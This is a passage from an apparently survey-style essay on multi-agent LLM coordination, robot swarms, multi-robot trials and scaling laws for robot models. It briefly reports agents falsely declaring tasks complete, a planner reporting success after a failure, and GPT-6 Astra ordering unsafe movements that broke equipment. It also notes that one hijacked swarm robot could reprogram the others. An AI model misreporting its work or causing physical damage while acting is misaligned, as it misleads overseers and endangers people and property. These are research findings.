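Every task has a parallel and a sequential version. In the parallel version, all agents can go everywhere, so one agent could do the whole job. In the sequential version, each agent has to stay in its own part of the flat, and agents must hand objects to one another. They can do this only when they are within two metres of each other. If several agents grab the same object at once, the simulator gives it to one of them at random and the others lose their turn.

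On parallel tasks, the team shares 60 steps: a lone agent gets all 60, each member of a pair gets 30, and each member of a team of five gets 12. Sequential tasks always have two agents, who share 80 steps. In the standard arrangement, called broadcast, each agent may send one message to all the others before every step. The household simulation pauses while they write, so delays carry no penalty.

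Liu and colleagues tested 15 models on the parallel tasks, first alone and then in pairs. A second agent raised the success rate for ten models, left it unchanged for two and lowered it for three. On average, the rate rose by about 3.6 percentage points. GPT-5-mini solved 90.6% of the tasks alone and one more task as a pair.

Models of low or middling ability gained the most. Qwen3-VL 32B rose from 58.3% to 80.2%, and GLM-4.6V from 59.4% to 71.9%. Strong models had less room to improve, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that groups help less where a single agent already does well. But the weakest models gained little. Llama 4 Scout stayed at 25.0%, perhaps because an agent that cannot do its own part can do little to help a partner. The larger InternVL3.5 model fell from 83.3% to 71.9%, so a model that does well alone can do worse with a partner.

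### Where extra agents stop helping

For larger teams, Liu and colleagues used two models from the same family. The table gives the percentage of parallel tasks each team completed, with and without messages.

| Agents | Steps each | 8B model | 8B, no messages | 32B model | 32B, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35.4 | – | 58.3 | – |
| 2 | 30 | 45.8 | 27.1 | 80.2 | 58.3 |
| 3 | 20 | 52.1 | 39.6 | 83.3 | 50.0 |
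| 4 | 15 | 46.9 | 32.3 | 84.4 | 46.9 |
| 5 | 12 | 45.8 | – | 74.0 | – |

Success rises with team size and then falls, peaking at three agents for the smaller model and four for the larger one. In teams of five running on the larger model, two agents tried to grab the same object at least once in 57.4% of the tasks. Each agent had only 12 steps, so it had few to waste on such conflicts.

The curve may look different for better models. Both models in the table gained a lot from a second agent, but a model that gains almost nothing from one, such as GPT-5-mini, might peak at one or two agents. Larger teams helped most clearly on the hardest tasks. With seven objects to move, the 32B model succeeded 38.5% of the time alone and 75.0% with four agents. The 8B model's success rate doubled from 7.7% to 15.4% with three agents, but there were only about 13 such tasks, so it succeeded on two instead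 of one.

Equal numbers of steps did not mean equal computation, because a pair running on the 32B model used about 4,700 tokens per step with messages and about 3,000 without. Without messages, the pair did no better than a lone agent, so its gain of 22 points depended entirely on the messaging stage. At that stage, the model also reasons briefly before deciding whether to send a message, and some of the gain may come from this extra reasoning. An experimenter could test this by giving a lone agent an additional planning call before every action.

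A pair has one advantage that the shared budget doesn't reflect. Its members move at the same time, so they use up 60 steps in 30 rounds, and the table may be ready sooner. This advantage comes from having two bodies, so a single model that controlled both would have it too.

The agents in these tests also received a list of where to find each object, which a robot in a real home would rarely have. When Liu and colleagues removed the locations and allowed 80 steps, success fell steeply. With the 32B model, one agent solved 21.9% of the tasks and two agents solved 26.0%. With GPT-5-mini, the figures were 32.3% and 34.4%. The gains from adding a second agent were small, even though it might be expected to help most when the locations are unknown.

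### Talking, leading and taking notes

Messages mattered most on the sequential tasks, where two agents that cannot leave their own rooms need to agree on which door to use for a handover and when. Pairs of Gemma 4 31B agents solved 82.3% of these tasks with messages and 17.7% without. For Qwen3.5 9B, removing messages cut success from 61.5% to 6.2% and raised the share of failed handovers from 40.0% to 90.3%.

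In another arrangement, one agent acted as leader. The others reported to it, and it gave every agent an instruction for the next step. Having a leader usually helped pairs a little. Gemma 4 31B improved by about three points on both versions of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 did equally well on the sequential tasks with and without a leader.

The leader became a bottleneck in larger teams because it had to read every report and direct every agent at each step. Teams running on the 8B model did best with two agents when they had a leader and with three when everyone broadcast. Putting a stronger model in charge of weaker ones helped only partly. The mixed team completed almost as many parts of the tasks as a team of strong agents but finished far fewer whole tasks. Weak helpers were good enough in Żywot and colleagues' experiment because they only had to make short searches, whereas a household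 worker has to recognise a wine glass and carry it to the right table.

Liu and colleagues also replaced messages with a shared memory, a form of stigmergy in which agents recorded their findings and claimed the next object they meant to fetch. This raised success on parallel tasks and used far fewer tokens, but it lowered success on sequential tasks, probably because agents have difficulty arranging to meet through notes in the shared memory.

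Liu and colleagues sorted the messages by keyword to see which kinds were useful. For each kind, the table shows the agents' success rate in runs that contained it minus their success rate in runs that did not, in percentage points.

| Kind of message | Parallel | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete request ("grab the second apple") | +12.2 | +13.1 |
| Own location | +9.1 | +7.6 |
| Own plan | +4.6 | +16.9 |
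| Object found | +5.0 | −6.7 |
| Broad division of tasks or rooms | +1.9 | −11.5 |
| Correction of a mistake | −6.7 | −11.3 |
| Question about a teammate's state or position | −10.1 | −15.5 |

These correlations do not show that agents should make concrete requests and stop asking questions, because agents ask more questions when they are stuck or cannot find something. The unadjusted figures for corrections are misleading for a similar reason, since an agent can only correct a mistake after somebody has made one. When Liu and colleagues compared runs with similar numbers of wrongly grabbed objects, corrections were associated with higher success, by 2.4 points on parallel tasks and 11.8 on sequential ones. They did not adjust the figure for concrete requests in this way. That figure also pools all the models, so it may partly reflect that better models make clearer requests.

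Messages can spread errors too. In one run, an agent announced that it had found the wine glass and would grab it, but picked up a bowl by mistake and put that on the table. Its teammates assumed the glass was taken care of and stopped looking for it. In 1% to 1.5% of runs, an agent wrongly declared the whole task complete, and all of those runs failed.

### How much the household organised itself

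The broadcast teams on parallel tasks come closest to self-organisation. They divide the work through messages, without being told who should fetch what. The designers fixed the goal, the turns for talking and acting, and the instruction to keep everyone busy. They also assigned the rooms in the sequential version, which largely determines who does what, and the team structure in the version with a leader.

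Liu and colleagues measure the division of labour by

*D* = (1 − Σ*s*²) / (1 − 1/*n*)

where *s* is the share of the finished parts that one agent completed, the sum runs over all agents, and *n* is their number. If one of two agents completes three parts and the other completes one, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and *D* is 0.75. An even split gives 1. The measure therefore captures how evenly agents share the work but not whether they specialise, and two agents that picked up objects at random would also score high. Each task also starts afresh, so the experiment cannot show whether a team would develop lasting roles.

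Some of the order may come from the model that all members share, since agents can agree because they reason alike. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) reports that separate copies of one model usually choose compatible goals after exchanging their rankings of the available goals once, with no further discussion. This would be useful for robots with a poor radio link. In the simulated flats, however, teams did much worse without messages, so reasoning alike was clearly not enough.

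### Language models in robot swarms

Researchers in swarm robotics have studied teams without leaders for decades. A classical swarm consists of many simple robots, perhaps hundreds, that each follow a few rules and communicate only with their neighbours. The engineer wants a result from the group, such as all robots gathering in one spot, but can only program the individual robots. Roboticists call this the micro–macro link problem.

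*How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2026) describes two uses for language models and related networks. As designers, models would write the robots' control programs before or during a mission. As operators, they would run on board each robot, read its sensor data and messages from its neighbours, and choose its actions. In one illustration, a robot detects a loose bolt, and its operator model tries to call a function for handling it, but none exists. A designer model then writes the function and sends it to the swarm, and the robot tries again.

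The simple robots in a classical swarm can do little alone, so their collective abilities come from their interaction. A robot with a language model on board, by contrast, would bring a great deal of knowledge to the swarm. Strobel and colleagues suggest that such robots could start looking for victims after finding a collapsed building, even if nobody had programmed them to. That would be useful, but a single robot with the same model might do the same, so it would be harder to tell how much of the swarm's competence was collective.

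The article by Strobel and colleagues is a viewpoint, not an experiment, and it describes several obstacles. Models are not usually trained to predict what a group will do when every member runs the same program. Strobel and colleagues therefore propose simulating each new program, having a model watch a video of the result, and revising the program if the swarm does not behave as intended. This is harder with operators, whose decisions are less predictable. Human effort may also shift from writing programs to writing prompts. Most models learned from data that people produced, which may not resemble what a small robot perceives.

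Hardware is another constraint. A robot underwater or in a mine may have no connection to a data centre, so its model has to fit on board, and smaller models tend to be less accurate. Prompts also get longer as more robots send messages. If every robot sends one message to every other, the total number of messages grows quadratically, though Strobel and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. A hundred robots would exchange 9,900 messages per round. If each heard only from its ten nearest neighbours, the number would fall to 1,000.

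A swarm may also split into groups that lose contact and develop incompatible plans. Suggested remedies include giving all robots the same prompt, making the models' answers less random and letting the robots vote. These would make the robots more consistent, but Riedl's guessing game shows that identical agents cannot easily divide a task. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that differences between robots can help a swarm explore. They also warn that an attacker could take over one robot and use its messages to reprogram the others.

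Movement may give a swarm an advantage. Werfel (2026), in *Fluid thinking about collective intelligence*, compares mobile robots and ants with networks whose units stay in place. Mobile units can learn by changing their surroundings, and for certain tasks a group that moves can match a fixed one with far fewer units. Werfel also argues that the same principle can help engineers design smaller fixed networks, so it does not favour only swarms.

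### Trials on physical robots

Few physical trials have used language models to coordinate a team, and most of the evidence that Dong and colleagues survey comes from simulation. Of the 22 systems in their comparison, ten rely on a central planner, five are decentralised, five combine the two, and two compare different arrangements. *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* likewise observes that coordination often depends on a coordinator built into the platform.

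The most varied team is in *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence* by Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues (2025), who sent two to four robots on 16 missions in an office park. The fleet had a small wheeled robot, a larger rugged one, a four-legged Spot and a drone. In one mission, GPT-4.1 split a request to deal with a chemical spill into subtasks, and a separate program assigned each to the nearest capable robot. Two robots searched for the container in parallel, and a third delivered a containment package once they had found it.

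The team completed 87.5% of the missions. Its robots have different specialities, as Prorok recommends, but one model plans for all of them. In a smaller test of six missions, Ravichandran and colleagues stopped feeding the robots' findings back to the planner, and the team completed none. Sharing information was therefore essential even with only one model planning. One physical mission failed because the planner misread a failure report and reported success.

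*LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025) introduces CoMuRoS, in which a central task manager reassigns work when something unexpected happens. *FLEET* (2025) combines a language model with a formal scheduler and tests it on two Spot robots, one with a thermal camera and one with an ordinary camera. In *CoPlanVLM* (2026), GPT-4o plans paths for two small wheeled robots from an overhead picture.

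The robots in *Heave-Ho* are physically coupled. A vision-language model on the leader's side uses the leader's camera to choose the group's next movement, such as a lift or a step to the left. The leader says the command aloud, and the other robots recognise it through their microphones. All of them start at the next slot on a common time grid, so small differences in when they hear the command do not matter.

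| System | Robots | Task | Result | Who assigned the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and colleagues | 2–4, mixed | Outdoor missions | 14 of 16 | Central model and optimiser |
| CoMuRoS | Mixed team | Recovering from unexpected events | 9 of 10 | Central task manager |
| *FLEET* | 2 Spots | Inspections | Faster than a decentralised baseline | Central scheduler |
| *CoPlanVLM* | 2 wheeled robots | Following planned paths | 15 of 18 | Central model |
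| Chen and colleagues | 2 humanoids | Carrying a box through a narrow door | 6 of 10 | Designated leader |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 humanoids | Carrying a box along an L-shaped corridor | 7 of 10 | Designated leader |

Chen and colleagues also report 92 successes in 100 physical trials across all their tasks. A person gave the commands in some of these trials, so this figure mainly shows how well the robots can carry things together. When a person chose the movements, the robots succeeded in 9 of 10 trials at the door and 10 of 10 in the corridor.

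No team in the table worked out its own roles. *HEROIC* (2026) describes a somewhat freer design for search missions, with no central planner and robots that communicate only in natural language. If the drones would have to fly dangerously low to recognise the target, they stop searching and guide the ground robots instead. The roles change during the mission, but by a rule the designers wrote.

The best sign of decentralised ability in these trials comes from a low-level controller rather than from language-based coordination. In *Heave-Ho*, every robot runs its own copy of a learned controller 50 times a second. The controller receives no data on the partners' positions and detects the partners only through forces in the object they share. Chen and colleagues trained it on pairs, and in simulation, teams of four, eight and ten robots used it to carry a table without retraining. This resembles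 part of what Wang and Liu mean by collective scalability, although the designers gave each robot its place around the table and larger teams did not take on unfamiliar kinds of work.

### One model for all the bodies

None of these studies compares a self-organising team on physical robots with a single model that controls every robot and uses the same amount of computation. Such a comparison would also have to give both sides the same information, because a central controller usually receives more. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) has a suitable design for simulated robots. It compares one model for both robots with one model for each, in both cases with full and with partial views of the surroundings.

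In RoCo, an earlier study of simulated robot arms that Dong and colleagues discuss, a central planner did better than negotiating agents on four of six tasks, but the planner could also see everything, while the agents could not. In another earlier simulation study, Yongchao Chen and others gave every arrangement the same task information. In simple two-dimensional tasks with up to 32 robots, the most successful arrangement had a central planner whose proposals the individual robots could criticise. A central planner without this feedback used fewer calls and tokens. With three or six simulated arms, both kinds of central planner succeeded in all ten runs.

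The results on physical robots also favour central decisions, but not conclusively. On mixed inspections, *FLEET*'s central schedule kept the two Spots further apart and finished sooner than the decentralised baseline. On a simpler manoeuvre, in which the robots took turns to advance, the central schedule and the baseline did equally well.

Chen and colleagues make the starkest comparison, on two physical and three simulated tasks. A small model they trained as the team's single decision-maker succeeded in 86% of trials. GPT-6 Astra, in the same role but without special training, succeeded in 42%. Under CHORUS, in which each robot runs its own copy of a trained model and decides for itself, the team succeeded in 12%.

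The low figure for CHORUS is weak evidence about self-organisation, because the copies had no way to agree on when to move. They failed every trial in which the robots had to carry something together but succeeded in 6 of 10 handovers, where timing matters less. A fairer comparison would use a team whose members could speak to one another and choose their own leader. Chen and colleagues' robots already have the speakers and microphones for this, and any of them can lead, but so far the designers choose the leader.

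## Evidence from scaling single models for robots

Believers in the monolithic model predict that a robot will complete more tasks, including unfamiliar ones, as its model gets more parameters, data and computing power. Researchers can test this prediction on one robot. Some have looked for the trend by fitting curves to the results of models built for robots. Others have let general models such as GPT-6 Astra control a robot directly.

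### What a robot scaling law predicts

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers for experiments that varied the amount of data, the size of the model or the computing power. They fitted a separate curve to each experiment. For data, it has the form

error = (*A*/*D*)^*α* + *E*

The error is the share of attempts that fail, and *D* is the number of demonstrations. *A* is a constant, *α* determines how quickly the error falls as *D* grows, and *E* is the error that remains however much data the model gets.

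The median *α* for data was 0.217. Suppose that *E* is zero and that a robot fails 40% of the time after training on 1,000 demonstrations. Halving its failure rate would take 2^(1/0.217), or about 24, times as much data. The robot would fail 20% of the time after about 24,000 demonstrations, 10% after about 595,000, and 1% after about 24 billion. The largest robot dataset Sartor and Thompson knew of had 2.5 million episodes. Halving the error takes 56 times as many parameters if only model size increases, or 736 times as much computation if only computing power increases.

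A factor of 24 is much less discouraging than the factor of 1,000 in the first example for Prorok's cost argument, but the amount of data needed depends on the task. The mean exponent was 0.389 for familiar tasks and 0.155 for unfamiliar ones. Halving the error therefore takes about 6 times as much data on familiar tasks and nearly 90 times as much on unfamiliar ones, where a general-purpose robot needs to improve.

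Sartor and Thompson also conclude that robot performance improves faster with scale than language performance does. This comparison is doubtful because their robot exponents describe failed tasks and the language exponents errors in predicting text.

The curves fit the data well, with a median R² of 0.93, compared with 0.60 for straight lines. But some experiments had only three measurements, and a curve with three adjustable parameters can pass close to most sets of three points. Sartor and Thompson also concentrated on exponents between 0 and 1, which excludes experiments where the error rose with more data. In the median experiment, the largest dataset was only ten times the smallest, which is usually too small a range for the error to halve even once.

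*Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, gives a further reason not to rely on one exponent. It reports power laws both for models that imitate recorded behaviour and for models that predict how their surroundings will change. The exponents depended heavily on the task, the network's design and the tokenizer, which cuts the data into pieces for the model to process. Sartor and Thompson put the exponents for computing power in this work between 0.03 and 0.31. Halving the error takes about nine times the computation with an exponent of 0.31 and about ten billion times with an exponent of 0.03.

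### Predicted movements and finished tasks

Companies have since trained robot models on far more data, but they often measure progress by prediction error. They show a model part of a recording, have it predict the next movement, and measure how far the prediction is from what the person or robot did. This costs less than testing the model on a physical robot.

Prediction error is an imperfect guide to success on real tasks. Suppose people reaching past a jar go left half the time and right the other half. A model that minimises its average squared error will predict the path in between, straight into the jar. Small risks of error also accumulate over a task. If each of 100 movements has a 1% chance of ruining the task, the robot completes it 37% of the time. Halving that chance raises the success rate to 61%, so the failure rate falls by less than half, from 63% to 39%.

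The robotics company Generalist has published the largest series of results. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes models that learned from 270,000 hours of manipulation in homes, warehouses and workplaces. After this general stage of training, called pretraining, Generalist trained the models further on particular jobs, such as sorting and hanging clothes. The prediction error on a job then followed

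*L* = (*K*/*D*)^*α*

where *D* is the number of recorded movement sequences in pretraining and *K* is a constant. A model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more pretraining, while models with 6 and 7 billion continued to improve. This supports the belief that a single robot network has to be large to make use of large amounts of data.

Generalist also tested GEN-0 on physical robots. Among models given only 5.6 hours of task-specific data, those with more pretraining completed more tasks. The best models, which had more than 550 hours of such data, reached success rates of up to 99% in some cases. Success rose with data, but the fitted law predicts errors in movements, not how often robots complete tasks. Generalist also found that the quality and variety of the data mattered more than its quantity.

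In April 2026, Generalist introduced GEN-1, a model trained on more than half a million hours of data. After training on about an hour of robot data per task, it serviced robot vacuum cleaners, folded boxes and packed phones, each with a success rate of 99%. GEN-0 averaged 64% on the same tasks, and a version of GEN-0 without pretraining averaged 19%.

The difference between 19% and 64% is good evidence that pretraining helps on real tasks, because both figures come from versions of the same model. The step from 64% to 99% is harder to attribute to scale. At Sartor and Thompson's median exponent, going from 270,000 to 500,000 hours would cut a failure rate of 36% to about 32%, not to 1%. GEN-1 also had more computing power, learned from its own experience on the robot, and used new techniques for running the model. Generalist says that GEN-1 is more accurately called a system than a model,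 and that some of the tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, tests how quickly a model picks up a new task. GEN-1.5 receives one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, keeps it in memory, and tries the task without changing its parameters. It succeeded 59% of the time on ten short tasks, such as opening jars and handling zips. After ten small updates to its parameters, based on five minutes of demonstrations per task, it reached 83%.

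AdA also adapted through its memory, but its designers had trained it to improve over repeated attempts. Generalist did not train GEN-1.5 to do this, so the ability seems to be a by-product of large-scale pretraining. The model's prediction error was still falling after eight months of training, but Generalist changed the network's design and the training method during that time, so the falling error does not cleanly measure the effect of more data.

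NVIDIA's results connect prediction error to performance on robots more directly. *EgoScale* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model that learned from 20,854 hours of first-person video of people, labelled with their movements. Its prediction error followed a log-linear law, falling by the same amount with each tenfold increase in data. Such a law must eventually break down, since the error cannot fall below zero. NVIDIA (2026) reports that the error strongly correlates with performance on physical robots.

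In its introduction to GR00T N1.7, an open model for humanoid robots, NVIDIA reports that increasing human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled average task completion. A doubling could be from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%, and only the second would make a robot useful for most jobs. Video of people is much easier to collect than robot demonstrations, so it is easier to increase twentyfold. For GR00T N1.7 itself, NVIDIA used about 32,000 hours of real robot and human data and about 8,000 hours of simulation.

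### General models as navigators

General models provide a different test, because companies did not build them mainly to control robots. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let fourteen general models steer simulated robots through buildings. Each model has two basic functions, one that returns a picture from the robot's front camera and one that carries out a short series of moves (forward, left, right or stop). The model receives no map, position or depth measurements, and no signal when the robot bumps into something, so it has to take another picture to find out what a move achieved.

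Some tasks require the robot to follow written directions, others to find a type of object or explore a home to answer a question. The table gives the percentage of successes, or of correct answers for the last test.

| Test | Best general model | Best listed trained policy | Human tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions (R2R-CE) | 83.0 | 77.4 | 94 |
| Directions (RxR-CE) | 89 | 76.5 | 83 |
| Object search (HM3D v1) | 81 | 79.1 | 85 |
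| Object search (HM3D v2) | 91 | 83.0 | 89 |
| Object search (MP3D) | 69 | 58.9 | 71 |
| Questions (HM-EQA) | 81.0 | 76.7 | 87 |

General models beat the listed trained policies on all six tests and the human tester on two. The comparison with the human is more closely matched, because the models and the tester used the same interface and the same 100 episodes per test, while the trained policies ran on full test sets under their own conditions. But there was only one tester, and the table shows the best of fourteen models for each test. Zhou and colleagues also cannot rule out that the companies trained their models on these benchmarks.

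Newer models generally did better. On R2R-CE, GPT-5.5 succeeded 46.0% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 75.7%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score.

Zhou and colleagues then placed seven of the models in SmartWay and O2C-Nav, two hand-designed navigation workflows. These determine when to call the model and how to use its answer, and they propose places for the robot to walk to. GPT-5.5 improved slightly, to 49% with SmartWay and 54% with O2C-Nav. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 82.3% to 65% and 69%, and Fable 5.1 fell from 83.0% to 62% with both.

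The fixed sequence of steps seems to have held the stronger models back. The proposed destinations probably did not, since Opus 5.5 scored 83.7% when it had to choose among such destinations but otherwise directed itself. This is the pattern one would expect from Sutton's essay, in which human design helps at first and later gets in the way. It also resembles MECoBench's finding that strong models had little to gain from a partner. But the workflows are assigned structure around a single model, so their failure is not evidence against groups that organise themselves.

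Help worked better when using it was optional. Opus 5.5 reached 85.7% when it could choose between basic moves and proposed destinations, and 88.0% when it also had software that builds a map and estimates the robot's position.

The study tested navigation, and the robots never picked anything up. Grasping needs more precision, because a gripper that is a few centimetres off misses the cup, while a robot that stops half a metre from the ideal spot may still have arrived. Even walking was harder in the physical world. In 31 trials on a four-legged robot, the model did not account for the body behind the camera and could turn too early, wedging the robot's rear in a doorway.

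### General models with arms and grippers

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Astra chose where each gripper should go, and conventional software calculated the joint movements. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials, ahead of all 40 trained policies on the public ranking, the best of which reached 19.3%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.9% of trials with the same interface.

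Astra's lead comes from tasks that require understanding more than precision. It succeeded 60% of the time at arranging numbers to form the largest possible number, while no trained policy exceeded 4.7%. But it never inserted tubes into a rack successfully, which the best trained policy did 59.3% of the time, and it built a tower in 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best trained policy. Astra also had the advantage of a written description of each task and its scoring, which the trained policies did not receive.

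One demonstration helped GEN-1.5, a model trained on physical interaction, to learn a task, but it did not help Astra, a general model. On 340 matched trials, Astra's success rate fell from 22.9% without a demonstration to 17.9% with one given as pictures and gripper positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra may have copied positions that were wrong for the new scene, or that it already understood the tasks but lacked the precision to carry them out.

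Some of Astra's failures came from the harness, the code around the model. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports that a different harness raised Astra's success on the same benchmark from 30% to 92% at sorting objects by verbal instruction, and from 4% to 34% at picking objects from a moving conveyor. Developers can therefore improve performance a great deal without a larger model.

General models have also improved quickly at controlling a physical robot. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general models on controlling a two-armed robot in six tasks from RoboDojo, such as stacking bowls and putting the cap on a pen. A model could take at most 40 actions per trial and received partial credit. For example, putting one of three objects into a safe earned 25%, and closing the lid on all three earned 100%.

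Gemini 4 Argon had the best average score, 48.4%, almost the same as Opus 5.5's. The score measures progress through the tasks, not how often models completed them. Five models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of their trials, but models rarely completed most of the other tasks. In the hardest task, standing up two bottles, the robot stood one up in 6 of 180 trials and never both, partly because Leet and colleagues had placed the bottles almost out of the arms' reach.

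The record score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. This pace cannot last, because one more doubling would bring the score to nearly 97%. The trend is strong evidence that general models are getting better at controlling robots. However, it relates scores to release dates, not to model size or training resources, so it does not separate the effect of scale from that of better training methods.

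### Small networks, slow answers

Sceptics point out that robot policies often use a small network to handle language and images, so advances in the largest general models may not reach robots. *Qwen-VLA* (Qwen Team, 2026), for instance, combines a vision-language network of 4 billion parameters with an action network of about 1.15 billion. A better chatbot would not improve such a robot unless its developers rebuilt it around a larger network that could still respond in time to control the arm.

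A supporter of scaling can now answer that a general model may control the robot itself. The rise from 0.9% with GPT-5.5 to 22.5% with Astra contradicts the claim that new frontier models make little difference to robotics. Small networks can also cover a wide range of tasks. Qwen-VLA handles both manipulation and navigation, and it averaged 76.9% on a physical two-armed robot in conditions unlike its training. It was weaker with moving objects, succeeding only 26.6% of the time without specific training.

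Speed is a more serious problem for direct control. GEN-1.5 issues 100 movement commands a second, so it would issue about 646 in the 6.46 seconds that Astra needed for one decision in Chen and colleagues' team experiment. In Leet and colleagues' tests, the fastest version of Astra completed a subtask about every 1.1 minutes, at $4.51 each. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost only $0.38 per subtask but took more than four minutes. Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning sometimes took so long that an arm overheated from holding its position against gravity.

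Speed and cost are both improving. In about two months, the best rate rose from 12.4 to 54.4 subtasks an hour, and the lowest cost fell from $2.36 to $0.38 per subtask, although different models set the two records. These improvements could soon make general models practical for tasks like tidying a shelf. But catching a falling glass requires a response within a fraction of a second, so it would probably need a fast controller on the robot even if large models became cheaper.

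A robot's mistakes can also cause physical damage. Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real hardware because Astra repeatedly ordered unsafe movements, some of which broke equipment, though nobody was hurt. Leet and colleagues used software that limited how far an arm could move in one action. This limit prevents sudden swings, but it does not detect when a slow push is about to crack a plate.

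More capable models may avoid more of these accidents, but they also improvise more. Generalist acknowledges that unplanned behaviour can be both a strength and a liability. For example, a robot that removes an obstacle nobody mentioned is helpful if the obstacle is a sheet of paper, but less helpful if it is someone's hot drink. Scaling alone does not teach a robot which improvisations its owner would accept.

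### Can a robot learn touch from pictures?

Rodney Brooks, who built robots from layers of simple behaviours, raised a more basic objection in 2025. He argued that humanoid robots will not become dexterous by learning from videos of people. A video shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or when an object begins to slip. He also pointed out that machine learning succeeded with speech and images after engineers had spent decades working out how to capture and prepare such data, and that there is no comparable tradition for touch.

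The bowls in Leet and colleagues' experiment had walls so thin that the gripper gave almost the same reading whether it held a bowl or nothing. A person would have felt the difference. The stronger models lifted the gripper and looked, while the weaker ones often let go of a bowl they were already holding securely. The stronger models could compensate for the missing sense of touch, but this took extra actions, and looking would not have warned them that a bowl was starting to slip.

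Brooks is also right that touch data is difficult to standardise. *Innata-0* (Innata Team, 2026), which introduces a robot system with touch sensors, notes that signal quality and coverage vary between sensor types. Its developers therefore record which contact areas the sensors cover, because a model might otherwise take a missing reading to mean that the hand touched nothing.

NVIDIA's result is the most direct challenge to Brooks, because more video of people improved robots' performance, including that of hands with 22 independently controlled movements. GEN-1's phone packing and GEN-1.5's jar opening also show that robots can learn fairly delicate work from large amounts of recorded human activity. However, Generalist collected its data with devices that people wear or hold, which record movements and other sensor readings along with images, rather than relying on ordinary video.

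Supporters of scaling can therefore accept much of Brooks's argument and conclude that developers should scale up touch data as well. That is a reasonable answer if touch data becomes cheap to collect and sensors become consistent enough for their data to be combined. Until then, success at folding boxes with a gripper does not show that the same method will produce a robot hand that can find a key in a pocket.

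### When one robot has two models

Many leading robot systems divide control between two parts. A slow planner, usually a vision-language model, selects the next step based on images of the scene, and a fast controller turns that step into movements. When someone asks the robot to clear a table, the planner might select "put the cup in the sink". The controller then moves the arm to the cup, adjusts the grip and corrects the arm's path many times a second while the planner generates the next step.

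Zhang and colleagues describe two ways of connecting the planner to the controller. In Hi Robot, the planner gives the controller instructions in words. In Figure AI's Helix, the planner sends a list of numbers that represents the situation, and the controller runs 200 times a second. The numbers can convey details that are hard to put into words, but people cannot read them to find out why the robot did something.

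The planner may also intervene in individual movements. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* describes a test in which π0.5, a trained robot policy, proposed each movement and Astra either accepted or corrected it. In 50 trials, 85.6% of the control steps followed π0.5 and 14.4% came from Astra. These shares do not measure how much each contributed to success, since even a single correction could prevent a failure.

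Whether such a system is monolithic depends on how its parts learn. Qwen-VLA has a vision-language part and an action part, but its developers train them together, so mistakes in movement can change both. It is reasonable to regard them as two parts of one network. Astra and π0.5 together are not monolithic, because different companies trained them as separate models.

Innata-0 separates planning from movement more fully. A planning agent divides a long task into steps, remembers what has happened, checks the results and initiates recovery when something goes wrong, while a robot model carries out the movements. The Innata Team argue that models on their own struggle to remain reliable over long tasks. In *Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey of robots directed by agents, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that better movement prediction is not enough for long tasks, because the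 robot must also track its progress and recover from failures.

These systems are evidence against the strongest version of the scaling view, which holds that one network with no other parts is already the best design for a robot. They do not support self-organising collectives either, because the designers decide which part plans and which part controls movement, and the controller cannot negotiate with the planner or take over its role. Under the definitions used for groups of language models, this structure is assigned. Usually only one part is an LLM agent, and it uses the controller as a tool.

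Supporters of scaling may see the division as a temporary answer to slow hardware and expect one faster network to make the division unnecessary eventually, while supporters of collectives may see it as the first step towards robots with many cooperating parts. The evidence would favour the second view only if the parts worked out for themselves who does what, and then did better than a single network with the same data and computing power. None of these scaling studies includes such a group, so even a steep curve for a single model doesn't show whether a collective would have improved faster.

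## Observations of agent groups outside the laboratory

Most laboratory groups are small and run for a few hours or days, so experiments could miss forms of organisation that take weeks or thousands of agents to develop. In 2026, researchers began to study larger and longer-lived groups on a public website and in working software projects. They could observe these groups but had little control over them.

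### How Moltbook works

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents post in topical communities, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down, as people do on Reddit. People may read the site but are not supposed to post. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the agents take part alongside other jobs, such as personal assistant or programmer. Meta bought the site in March (Reuters, *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook*, 2026).

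Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, describes how agents on Moltbook are usually set up. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and a file describes each agent's personality. A timer wakes the agent at intervals of four hours or more. The agent then looks through the site, decides whether to post or comment, and goes dormant again. Moltbook also supplies an instruction file that suggests topics, such as something the agent helped its human with that day.

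Moltbook's homepage has advertised more than 2.8 million agents, but registrations are a poor measure of the site's size because one person could register hundreds of agents. When the site claimed 1.5 million agents, security researchers found that the agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts.

### Three weeks of posts and replies

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, analysed a public archive of Moltbook's first three weeks, which covers 90,704 active agents and more than 2.73 million interactions. They looked for specialised roles, the spread of information and cooperative problem-solving.

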